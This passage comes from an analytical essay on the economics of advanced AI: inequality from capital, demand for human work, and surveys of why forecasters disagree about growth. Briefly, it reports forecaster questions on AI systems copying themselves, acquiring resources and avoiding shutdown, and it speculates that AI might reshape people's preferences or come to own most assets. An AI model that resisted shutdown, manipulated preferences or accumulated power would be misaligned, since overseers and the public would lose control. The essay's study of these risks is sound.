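The first assumption would produce a lot of inequality by itself. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel suggest it could reach about 0.95, because poorer people hold much of their wealth in houses, which would gain little from automation, while ownership of company shares is far more concentrated. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

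Inequality would then stop growing if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Suppose one family has 100 times as much wealth as another and both earn 10% a year. If both save half of their returns, the richer family is still 100 times as rich after 50 years. If the richer family saves 80% while the other still saves half, it is 409 times as rich. So the forecast that inequality will grow forever depends on how people save and invest, even if Trammell and Patel are right about the machines.

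Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share may rise but doubts that it will approach 100%. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, that would require the number of machines per worker to grow forever. Investors will pay for more machines only if the return covers the machines' yearly loss in value and a reward for waiting. AI chips lose value quickly because better ones keep coming out. Albrecht suggests that they might lose 30% a year and that investors might want another 3%, so the chips would have to return at least 33% a year to attract more investment.

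If a machine costs one unit of output in the economy with an elasticity of 2, each additional machine adds at least 0.25 units a year, a return of 25%, however many machines there already are. With a hurdle of 13%, investors would keep adding machines forever and labour's share would fall towards zero. With a hurdle of 33%, they would stop at about ten machines per worker, and workers would still receive 24% of income. An elasticity above 1 is therefore not enough for Trammell and Patel's conclusion. However, the fast progress that makes chips obsolete also makes new ones more productive. In several of the models Trammell and Korinek survey, machines improve without limit, so the return would eventually exceed any fixed hurdle.

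Albrecht also challenges Trammell and Patel's argument that a global tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich, would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. If savers insist on the same return after tax, the tax reduces the number of machines, which makes workers less productive. In the example with the 33% hurdle, a 50% tax on investors' net return raises the hurdle to 36%. The number of machines per worker falls from about ten to about five, and wages fall by a fifth. Even if the government gave workers all the revenue, they would be about 6% worse off.

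This is a serious objection to taxing capital during the decades when people still earn most of their income from work. It matters much less at the end of the process Trammell and Patel describe, when people have hardly any wages to lose. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth but think it would be worth it for anyone who wants to limit inequality. The calculation also assumes that savers would rather spend their money than accept a lower return. If very rich people went on saving anyway, more of the tax would fall on them.

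The assumption that fortunes will remain secure is about politics. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Astral Codex Ten), a reply to an earlier essay with a similar conclusion, Scott Alexander thinks voters may well tax "immortal unemployed plutocrats" more heavily than they tax the rich today, when the economy still needs capitalists. Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution would become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work.

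They worry more about capital moving abroad. Suppose an investor owns equal amounts in two countries, one country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. With a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country in about a decade. With a return of 100%, this takes a year. The low-tax country might then outgrow the rest of the world and become too powerful for other countries to punish.

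A reader commenting on the essay questions whether people will own the capital at all. AI systems might know far more than human investors about which new assets are worth having, and end up owning most of them. In that case, the heirs of today's rich would lose out along with everyone else.

### Would people still pay for people?

Even if a machine could play the piano perfectly, some people would still want to hear a human pianist. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that such preferences could keep many people in work. As machines make ordinary goods cheap, people will have more to spend on what Imas calls the relational sector, where customers partly value the involvement of a person. This sector includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and art. Something similar happened when farming became more productive. The share of American workers in farming fell from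 about 40% in 1900 to less than 2% today, because people could eat only so much and spent their extra income on other things.

Imas and Graelin Mandel tested part of this idea by having people bid for art prints. People bid 44% more for a human-made print when it was the only copy than when there were many copies, but only 21% more for an AI-made print. Buyers seem to regard anything made by AI as easy to reproduce, even when they know only one copy exists. But the experiment covered a single luxury good, so we can't infer from it what share of their income people would spend on human services if they were a hundred times as rich.

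Even a weak preference for human work could have a large effect, as Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows with a formula for a person's wellbeing:

10 × (1 − *e*^−*K*) + (1 − *e*^−*L*)

Here *K* is the amount of machine-made goods the person consumes, *L* is the amount of human work, and *e* is about 2.718. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 points of wellbeing and human work at most 1. Suppose there is always one unit of human work per person. With one unit of machine-made goods, people spend 9% of their income on human work. With five units they spend 52%, and with ten units 99%. By then another machine-made good adds almost nothing to anyone's wellbeing, so the price of these goods has fallen much faster than their quantity has grown.

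Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero, mainly because AI will invent new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. Human services also take up customers' time, so someone with much better entertainment available might not go to an average concert even if it were free.

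Imas replies that performers are a poor guide because the relational sector is much broader. The categories Imas has in mind already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. But many of those people have jobs because machines can't yet do the work, so the figure doesn't show how many patients, for example, would choose a human nurse over an equally good machine that cost a tenth as much. Imas also claims that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy even if labour's overall share falls, which is a narrower claim than the one Trammell disputes.

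Workers could still earn a good living from a small share of total income. If labour's share fell from 60% to 5% while the economy became 100 times as large, average wages would be more than eight times as high with the same number of workers. The average could be misleading, though, if a few famous entertainers earned most of the wages.

Better data would help settle the dispute. Imas wants researchers to measure how much customers would pay to keep a person in one part of a service, such as a doctor who delivers the diagnosis after machines have done everything else. Such studies would show which jobs have some protection today, but they could not measure what people will spend on once they can buy things that nobody has invented yet.

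Imas also warns that the argument works best for rich countries. Much of the work in poorer countries is making standard goods for export, and people who buy a cheap shirt seldom care who sewed it. A garment worker in Bangladesh cannot easily offer care or companionship to customers in London. If machines took over the sewing, that worker's wage might get very little support from rich customers, even if they strongly preferred human work.

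## Do people who disagree about AI's future disagree about the technology?

Trammell and Imas can both assume that machines will do every job and still disagree about wages, because they have different expectations about how people will spend their money. Other disputes about AI may be about what the machines will be able to do. The distinction is useful because a better AI model might settle a dispute about capability, but we would learn little from it about what rich people will want to buy.

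In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts of AI's effect on growth and concluded that the forecasters disagreed mainly about how quickly AI would improve, not about economics. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence and most economists don't. But published forecasts are hard to compare because they rarely make the same assumptions about future AI. A survey that gave all respondents the same descriptions of future AI reached the opposite conclusion.

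### One description of AI, many forecasts

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) ask separately how capable AI will become, what will happen to the economy if it becomes that capable, and what governments should do about it. For their Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

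The survey described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described capability and not adoption, which regulation or social norms might delay.

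On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table gives each group's median forecasts for the middle of the century.

| | Yearly growth, 2045–49, all things considered | Yearly growth, 2045–49, after rapid progress | Adults in the labour force in 2050, after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54% |
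| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 55% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 58% |

About 62% of American adults are in the labour force today, and economists expected that share to fall to 55% if AI progresses rapidly. By comparing their forecasts for rapid and slow progress, Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs, and demographic and other trends for the rest. Economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth after rapid progress, up from 71% in 2023. These would be large changes, but the 3.5% economic growth they forecast is below the American average for 1951 to 1973. In explaining their forecasts, economists cited the decades it took for electricity and computers to raise productivity, and shortages of energy and chips.

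### How much of the spread is about capability?

Karger and colleagues pooled economists' forecasts to see why they differ. Drawing a forecast from the pool means picking a scenario at random, using the economists' probabilities, then an economist, then a growth rate from the range that economist thought possible. The result could vary for four reasons.

| Source of the spread | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Labour force, 2050 |
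|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure what a given level of AI would do | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Economists disagree about what a given level of AI would do | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist is unsure how capable AI will be | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Economists disagree about how capable AI will be | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread comes from uncertainty that economists express in their own forecasts. About 98% of the part that comes from disagreement concerns what AI would do to the economy. A related panel survey in February 2026 is consistent with this. Its members thought rapid progress more likely than these economists did, but made much the same economic forecasts.

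Differing views on AI capability explain little of the economists' disagreement about growth. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Their typical answers imply that rapid progress would add about one percentage point to growth in 2025–29, so the difference between a 7% and a 20% chance changes a growth forecast by only about 0.13 points. The economists disagreed much more about how fast the economy would grow after rapid progress. A quarter expected growth of 2.9% or less and a quarter expected 4.5% or more, a gap of 1.6 points.

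If both economists instead thought rapid progress would bring growth of 30%, their forecasts would differ by almost four percentage points because of the same disagreement about how likely that progress is. The finding therefore depends on economists expecting even very capable AI to add fairly little to growth. It is good evidence about why economists disagree with one another, but weaker evidence about why they disagree with the AI insiders who expect growth of 30%, since few people with that view took part.

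The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast. Disagreement about whether the slow or the moderate scenario is more likely therefore counts as disagreement about economics. Separating the two would probably reclassify only one or two points of the 16.1, because economists' median growth forecasts for them were close, at 2.0% and 2.6%.

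The groups differed far more on policy than their forecasts would suggest. Only 14% of economists supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public. Yet economists expected it to do more for labour-force participation than any of the other five policies in the survey. Their opposition must therefore come from something other than doubt about that effect, such as the policy's cost or a view about what governments should do, and better forecasts of AI would be unlikely to change it.

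### What the scenarios leave open

Two people can read the same description of AI and imagine different capabilities. Each scenario covered both thinking and physical work, so one respondent might picture very capable software with clumsy robots while another pictured both advancing together. If they then forecast different growth rates, the calculation would count a disagreement about technology as one about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

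A bigger problem is that the scenarios and the growth forecasts cover different dates. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the earlier forecast covers 2025 to 2029, when much of that AI would not yet exist. The later forecast covers 2045 to 2049, and the scenarios don't specify how AI develops in between.

*FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by one of the superforecasters, shows how much this can matter. In a similar survey, the forecaster gave moderate progress a 48% chance and rapid progress 49%, and predicted growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050. In both scenarios, the forecaster expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s, so the choice between them made a difference of only a couple of years. Someone who thought AI would stop improving in 2031 could accept the same scenario and predict ordinary growth. The two would disagree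 about the technology of 2040, but the study would record a disagreement about economics.

The forecaster also doubts that the survey reached typical AI researchers. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, of whom 121 are in the final sample. They adjusted the economists' results for experience and location, but no adjustment can correct the bias that would arise if engineers who expect explosive economic growth were too busy to spend eight hours on the questionnaire.

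A conditional forecast doesn't isolate the effect of AI. A world in which AI advances rapidly probably also has more investment and fewer wars over chip factories, and respondents may take these into account. Economists' forecast of 3.5% growth after rapid progress is therefore a guess about that whole world, and part of the difference from 2.5% may have causes other than AI.

### Why argument has not closed the gap

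Hearing each other's reasons may not be enough to resolve people's disagreements about AI's future. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts for forecasts. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. At first, the median superforecaster gave this a 5% chance and the median AI expert 25%. After the groups read each other's arguments, with prizes for good explanations, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the experts' stayed at 25%.

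The institute then brought together 22 people, half sceptical about the danger from AI and half worried about it. They spent eight weeks on the question, and each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The institute published the results in 2024. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

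Two of the four disagreements that stood out were mostly about technology. The participants disagreed about when AI would far surpass people and how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals. The third disagreement, about how well society would respond, was about people's choices. The fourth, about whether it would stay difficult to kill everyone, was about both technology and choices.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was about capability, namely whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

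Some of the dispute was about timing. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a collapse in wellbeing, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

Asterisk's explanation is that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people mostly keep the beliefs they started with, which come from a lifetime of experience that has little to do with AI. In the 2024 study, sceptics tended to start from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the idea that more intelligent species often wipe out less intelligent ones.

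A superforecaster who gives explosive growth a 2.5% chance puts the odds at 1 to 39, and an expert who gives it 25% puts them at 1 to 3. If both accept an argument that doubles the odds, the superforecaster moves to about 5% and the expert to 40%. They agree about the strength of the argument, but the gap between them grows from 22.5 to about 35 percentage points. An argument would have to multiply the odds by 13 to bring the superforecaster up to 25%, and few arguments about events decades away are that strong.

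Public debates show a similar pattern. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. On existential risk and on jobs, optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but seldom about present facts. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of AI but not about how fast it will improve or whether people could recover from its failures. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs but disagree about whether AI's gains will go to a few people and whether displaced workers will find new jobs without government help.

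The categories in this study don't match the distinction between technology and choices, because a belief about causes can concern either. The method also requires guessing what speakers left out, since about three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise. But the comparison of Altman and Dalio clearly shows two people who expect similar machines but different economies.

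### One formula, two forecasts

Growth forecasts by professional economists can also differ because of the technology they assume. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, and separately Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, used the same formula to estimate how much AI would raise total factor productivity, meaning the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital:

productivity gain = exposed tasks × share worth automating × cost saving × labour's share

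The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out four inputs side by side. The first is the tasks that AI could affect, called "exposed" tasks, measured as a share of GDP. The second is the fraction of those tasks that firms would profit from automating, and the third is the average saving when they do. The fourth is labour's share of the value these tasks produce.

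| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | Technological |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | Mixed |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | Mostly technological |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | Economic |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **10** | |

No single input explains the tenfold gap. If Acemoglu had changed only the share of exposed tasks to Aghion and Bunel's figure, his forecast would have been 2.0%. If he had instead used only their figure for the share worth automating, it would have been 1.4%. That second share depends partly on the technology, through AI's running costs and reliability, and partly on wages and how hard it is for a firm to change the way it works.

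So the two forecasts differ largely about technology, but not about its future. Cunningham (2025) points out in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* that both effectively assume AI will get no better. Acemoglu's estimate therefore doesn't contradict a technologist who expects much faster growth from much better AI, because they are forecasting the effects of AI with different capabilities. This helps reconcile Cunningham with Karger and colleagues. People often make very different assumptions about AI when they can choose their own, and they still disagree about what follows when they have to use the same ones.

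### Three scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use a model they built at Anthropic's research institute to turn assumptions about AI into forecasts for the American economy in 2030. They allow for improvements in AI and attach no probabilities to their three scenarios.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
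| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Results** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

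Adoption rises across the three scenarios along with capability. The extreme scenario also assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people and that displaced office workers find it much harder to change occupation. A simple version of the model, which multiplies the inputs together as Acemoglu does, gives a productivity gain of 14.4% in the extreme scenario. With the same AI but the modest scenario's rate of adoption, the gain would be 4.8%.

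In the model, outcomes can also differ widely even when AI and its adoption stay the same. In the extreme scenario, if investors are slow to supply more capital, average wages end up 9% lower than they would have been without AI. If investors supply as much as firms want at the usual return, average wages end up 30% higher. If wages adjust at once, pay in office and professional work falls by 42% and unemployment among those workers is under 3%. If wages adjust very slowly, their pay rises by 3% but 24% of them are out of work. Two economists could therefore agree about what AI will be able to do by 2030 and how widely it will be used, but disagree about whether it will cause mass unemployment.

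Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran their answers through the model. The median respondent expected AI to match professionals at six of eight listed tasks by 2030, close to the capability in the extreme scenario. But the same respondent expected people to use AI for only 40% of the work it could do, and to work alongside it half the time. The median result was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. Someone who forecasts moderate growth may therefore still expect AI to be highly capable.

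### Weak links

Ben Moll and Alex Imas, for example, write in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening and will continue. Yet they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they say it isn't a forecast. They have also bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

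Much of the reasoning behind such views comes from the idea of weak links, which Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti developed in a 2026 paper. Producing almost anything takes many tasks, and the tasks are poor substitutes for one another (their elasticity of substitution is below 1). For example, a hospital that can diagnose patients instantly still needs surgeons, because extra diagnoses can't replace operations.

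Suppose every product requires a fixed mixture of tasks, AI does some of them instantly and for free, and everyone who used to do those tasks moves to the remaining ones. If AI takes over half of all work, twice as many people can do the other half, so output doubles. The table shows the resulting growth if this happened over 15 years and nothing else changed.

| Work that AI takes over | Output multiplies by | Growth per year |
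|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.7% |
| 75% | 4 | 9.7% |
| 90% | 10 | 16.6% |
| 99% | 100 | 36% |

Even free and perfect automation of half the economy would give growth within Moll and Imas's range. But the result depends heavily on how much work remains unautomated. A forecaster who expects AI to do 99% of all work predicts an economy ten times as large as a forecaster who expects 90% does, though the two may sound as if they nearly agree.

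Jones and Tonetti estimated their model from several decades of data on past automation. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), the model implies that AI will raise output by only about 4% by 2040, and that explosive growth might become visible after 2100. With other assumptions, the same model gives growth that passes 20% a year and keeps rising.

The essay replies that companies will aim their research at whatever holds production back, because they have the most to gain from improving it, whereas the model spreads new ideas across all tasks. It adds that the model doesn't separately account for AI that speeds up AI research, or for digital workers whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. It also argues that the past may be a poor guide because AI could change how quickly research produces ideas. This last reply resembles the Lucas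 critique, except that the change comes from a technology rather than a government policy.

The reply about research incentives seems strongest against a forecast that extends to 2100, since firms would have decades to work on the remaining bottlenecks. It is weaker over the next 10 or 15 years, the period Moll and Imas discuss. The essay also concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

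Moll and Imas list five assumptions that they think must all hold for growth to reach double digits soon.

| Assumption | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy | Mixed |
| People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates | Mixed: tastes and technology |
| Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it | Equilibrium claim |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value | Equilibrium claim |
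| AI automates research, so technology improves explosively | Mostly technological |

It isn't clear that all five are necessary. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15.4% even though faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030. Rapid automation of office work is enough for at least a year of double-digit growth in that model, but it might not sustain such growth for decades.

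Moll and Imas also don't agree with the technologists about capability as fully as they first appear to. The things they think could keep spending away from automated goods include "messy jobs", human services that customers value because a person provides them, and scarce physical inputs. A preference for human nurses is a fact about people, but if a job is too messy for AI, there is still a gap in what AI can do. Someone who expects that gap to close soon disagrees with Moll and Imas about the technology.

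### Organisations as the bottleneck

In a November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan focus mostly on how people and organisations adapt. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people can change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, building useful products, and the slower process in which firms adopt those products and reorganise around them.

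Kapoor and colleagues' position is easy to mistake for doubt about AI because someone who holds it might make the same forecast for 2030 as a sceptic who thinks the models will stop improving. But a breakthrough next month would undermine only the sceptic's view. Kapoor and colleagues do make one claim about the technology, that AI is much better at tasks whose results are easy to verify than at open-ended ones, and that the gap is growing.

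*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives another reason why rapid progress in AI might have small economic effects for a while. People have different strengths, so a team can cover its members' weaknesses, but copies of one AI model all have the same weaknesses. Suppose a project has three parts and is only as good as the worst of them. An AI scores 9, 9 and 2 on the three parts, and three human specialists each score 7 on their own part. The human team produces a project worth 7, while any number of copies of the AI produce one worth 2. If the AI's best scores rise to 100, its projects are still worth 2. If its worst score rises to 8, it can beat the human team by itself. In this example, years of progress would barely affect the economy, which might then change very quickly without any change in firms' willingness to adopt AI.

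The superforecaster who predicted growth of 32% a year doubts that old organisations will hold AI back for long, because capable AI could run new companies that have nothing to reorganise. This is partly a claim about technology, and it should become easier to test as such companies appear. If slow adaptation is the main obstacle, companies that started with AI should outgrow older rivals that use the same models. If they run into the same limits as those rivals, it is more likely that the AI still can't do some of the work.

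## When does the separation break down?

Economists can separate what a technology allows from what people will do only if some facts stay fixed while people respond to them. Advanced AI may leave fewer facts fixed than usual. People choose which AI systems to build, and those systems may change what people want and who has power over whom.

### Technology is itself a choice

In 1932 the economist John Hicks argued that when an input becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) reviews evidence that invention responds to financial incentives. A 1% larger market for a drug is associated with about 4% more new drugs. When the Union navy cut off American cotton during the Civil War, British inventors developed many new machines for spinning Indian cotton, but there was no similar surge in weaving inventions. Countries with ageing workforces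 file more patents for automation, but not for other technologies. Rivalry can have the same effect as profit. The United States built missiles quickly because it believed the Soviet Union was ahead.

What technology allows today depends partly on choices people made in the past. This applies to AI too. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that developers may invest too little in AI that helps workers do more. They blame poor incentives, the head start that past research gives to some kinds of AI, and a widespread belief in automation.

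In Acemoglu's theory of *directed technical change*, inventors choose whether to design machines for skilled or unskilled workers based on which is more profitable. Goods made by the scarcer kind of worker sell for more, which makes machines for those workers more valuable (the price effect). But machines for the more common kind of worker have more potential users (the market-size effect).

Suppose the number of skilled workers doubles relative to the number of unskilled workers, and let *σ* be the elasticity of substitution between the two. According to the formulas in Acemoglu's lecture notes *14.452 Economic Growth* (2024), the pay of skilled workers relative to unskilled workers is at first multiplied by 2^(−1/*σ*). Once inventors have responded, it is 2^(*σ* − 2) times its original level.

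| Elasticity | Relative pay of skilled workers, technology fixed | After inventors respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Down 37% | Down 29% |
| 2 | Down 29% | Unchanged |
| 2.5 | Down 24% | Up 41% |

Most estimates of this elasticity are between 1.4 and 2, so the last row is the least likely. But in every row, a forecaster who treats technology as fixed predicts too large a fall.

The reply is to start from what research could produce, rather than from which technologies exist. Acemoglu's model takes as given how many new machines of each kind a certain amount of research would produce, which economists call the innovation possibilities frontier. A forecast about AI in 2040 could similarly start from how much progress a billion dollars of research would produce in each direction, and then work out which direction companies and governments would fund.

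This preserves the separation, but the new primitive is much harder to measure. Nobody knows how much research it would take to make a very capable AI agent safe, while a tester can check what an agent does today. The objection also defeats the common argument that a particular AI system will be built whatever anyone does, because somebody has to pay for the system even if it is possible.

### Preferences and property may not stay fixed

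Some critics of economists' work on advanced AI think AI will also change the primitives that have nothing to do with research, including people's preferences. They compare people living alongside far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old whose parents can change most of the child's preferences, sometimes by force and often just by explaining consequences or offering new experiences.

If AI could do this to adults, some of the results in earlier sections would no longer be reliable. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, humanity can survive in the long run only if *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is greater than 1. A company whose AI could make people want more consumption might push *γ* below 1, and survival would then depend on which preferences the company wanted people to have.

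Economists can deal with part of this problem by taking the cost of changing people's preferences as given, instead of the preferences themselves. Suppose a hospital saves $1,000 for every patient who accepts a machine in place of a nurse. If changing a patient's mind costs $200, the hospital will do it, and the preference for human nurses that might have protected nurses' wages will disappear. If it costs $2,000, the hospital won't do it, and the preference will remain.

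That is enough to predict what patients will choose, but the separation breaks down when we try to judge whether they are better off. Economists usually call an outcome better for people if they prefer it. If a patient preferred the nurse before the persuasion and the machine afterwards, this standard gives two answers, and knowing more about the technology doesn't settle which one to use.

Preferences may also become harder to observe. The Australian Treasury's public lecture *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (2026) warns that economists have long inferred preferences from choices and skill from credentials, and that AI may weaken both signals. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers AI agents that shop for people and sometimes misread what they want. In a large market, these mistakes do not affect prices if they are independent and cancel out. But if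 millions of people use agents that favour the same marketplace, prices may stop reflecting what people want.

Property rights raise a similar difficulty. Owning something often means that a government or a company keeps a record of it, and the record protects the owner only while somebody powerful enough enforces it. Trammell and Patel assume this enforcement when they forecast that fortunes will last for generations. A more careful model would start from who could seize what, what they would have to give up to do it, and how likely they would be to succeed, as in the earlier example of rulers deciding whether to attempt a coup.

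Copying is more awkward, because every game starts with a list of players. Suppose 100 customers each pick a seller at random. One human seller and one AI seller get 50 customers each on average, but if the AI splits itself into nine companies, it gets 90. The AI now chooses the number of sellers, so the modeller should take the cost of copying as given instead. That works as long as we can count the copies. If they can also merge, or slowly drift apart in their goals, it may be unclear whether ten copies are ten players or one, and we can't look for an equilibrium until we know.

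The critics also object to dividing the economy into capital and labour. An AI system is like capital because factories make its hardware and people own it. But it may also be like labour because it can make decisions, learn new jobs and perhaps found companies. One economist who shares this worry would instead divide inputs into hardware, which does physical work, and software, which processes information.

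This division may well be better, but renaming the inputs doesn't by itself change any result. A machine that perfectly substitutes for a worker already counts as labour in every way that affects wages, however the formula labels it. The distinction starts to matter if AI systems earn and spend money for themselves, because the usual models assume that all income from capital goes to people.

### Ten ways to be wrong

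Critics have also tried to quantify the problem. Suppose an analysis ignores ten considerations, each of which could reverse its result, and the usual view of each has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that all ten views are right is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the ten considerations are independent and that being wrong about any one reverses the result. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. Suppose the considerations are independent, but a mistake about one reverses the result only one time in five. Each then has a 92% chance of not reversing the result, and there is a 43% chance that none of the ten does.

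The considerations may also have a common cause. Suppose there is an even chance that people keep control of AI. If they do, the usual view of each consideration is 95% likely to be right, and if they don't, it is 25% likely to be right. Each view still has a 60% chance of being right overall. But even if a single mistake would be fatal, the chance that all ten views are right is now 30%, about fifty times the original figure.

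So 0.6% is too precise and probably far too low, though even a 30% chance of being right would be low for a forecast stated without conditions. The same arithmetic applies to the critics' own predictions, which also depend on many things going a certain way. It doesn't weaken conditional claims such as "If property stays secure, fortunes will last," which can be true even if property is unlikely to stay secure.

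### Change that never settles

Even with the right primitives, there may be no equilibrium if the technology changes fast enough. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (Byrnes, 2025) starts from two well-established patterns. When the population grows, people find new productive things to do, so labour keeps its value. When demand for a manufactured product grows, factories make more of it, so in the long run it gets cheaper. Artificial general intelligence would be both a worker and a manufactured product. The first pattern implies that the chips, electricity and robots it needs will stay expensive, while the second implies they will get cheaper.

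Byrnes concludes that the price of AI cannot settle. If it is high, manufacturers will rush to build more AI. If it is low, AI systems will rush to find new profitable uses for themselves. Each expansion leads to the other, and Byrnes expects the economy to grow by far more than 100% a year.

Readers who discussed the essay with Byrnes made two useful replies. The first is that a price is high or low only relative to something else. A chip could be worth much more than it costs to make and still be worth a tiny fraction of a fast-growing economy. The second is that the price at any moment depends on whether supply or demand has shifted more.

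A small example shows what is right in both positions. Suppose that when there are *Q* AI systems, buyers will pay *D*/*Q* for another, and making another costs *Q*/*S*. The market clears when the two are equal, which gives

*Q* = √(*DS*) and price = √(*D*/*S*)

If *D* and *S* both double every year, the number of AI systems doubles every year and the price stays the same. If *S* triples while *D* doubles, the number grows by 145% a year and the price falls by 18% a year. The equilibrium changes every year and never becomes final, but economists are used to equilibria that move. Byrnes is still right that we can't work out the price from either pattern without estimating whether *D* or *S* grows faster. That estimate also matters for wages, since we saw that a person who competes with copies of an AI can earn only a fraction of what a copy costs to rent.

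The example assumes that everyone adjusts at once. Suppose instead that each year, firms, workers and lawmakers close half the gap between what they do and what would suit the latest technology. After a single jump of 10 units, the gap falls below 1 within four years. If the technology jumps by 10 units every year, the gap settles at about 10 units. If the jumps double in size each year, the gap keeps growing, and a forecast of what people would do once they had caught up describes a situation that never occurs.

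Slow adjustment can make a forecast wrong for years even if it is eventually right. When the number of American graduates rose quickly, their extra pay fell in the 1970s, then rose sharply in the 1980s. Acemoglu suggests this happened because technology took time to respond. In the bottom row of the table above, graduates would first lose 24% and later gain 41%.

The path matters even more if something irreversible can happen along the way. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software example, the attacker has few usable flaws when both sides are poor at searching for them, far more as both sides improve, and as few as at the start once both are very good. Comparing only the start and the end would show no change. But if attackers could cause a permanent disaster in the middle stage, society might never reach the final one.

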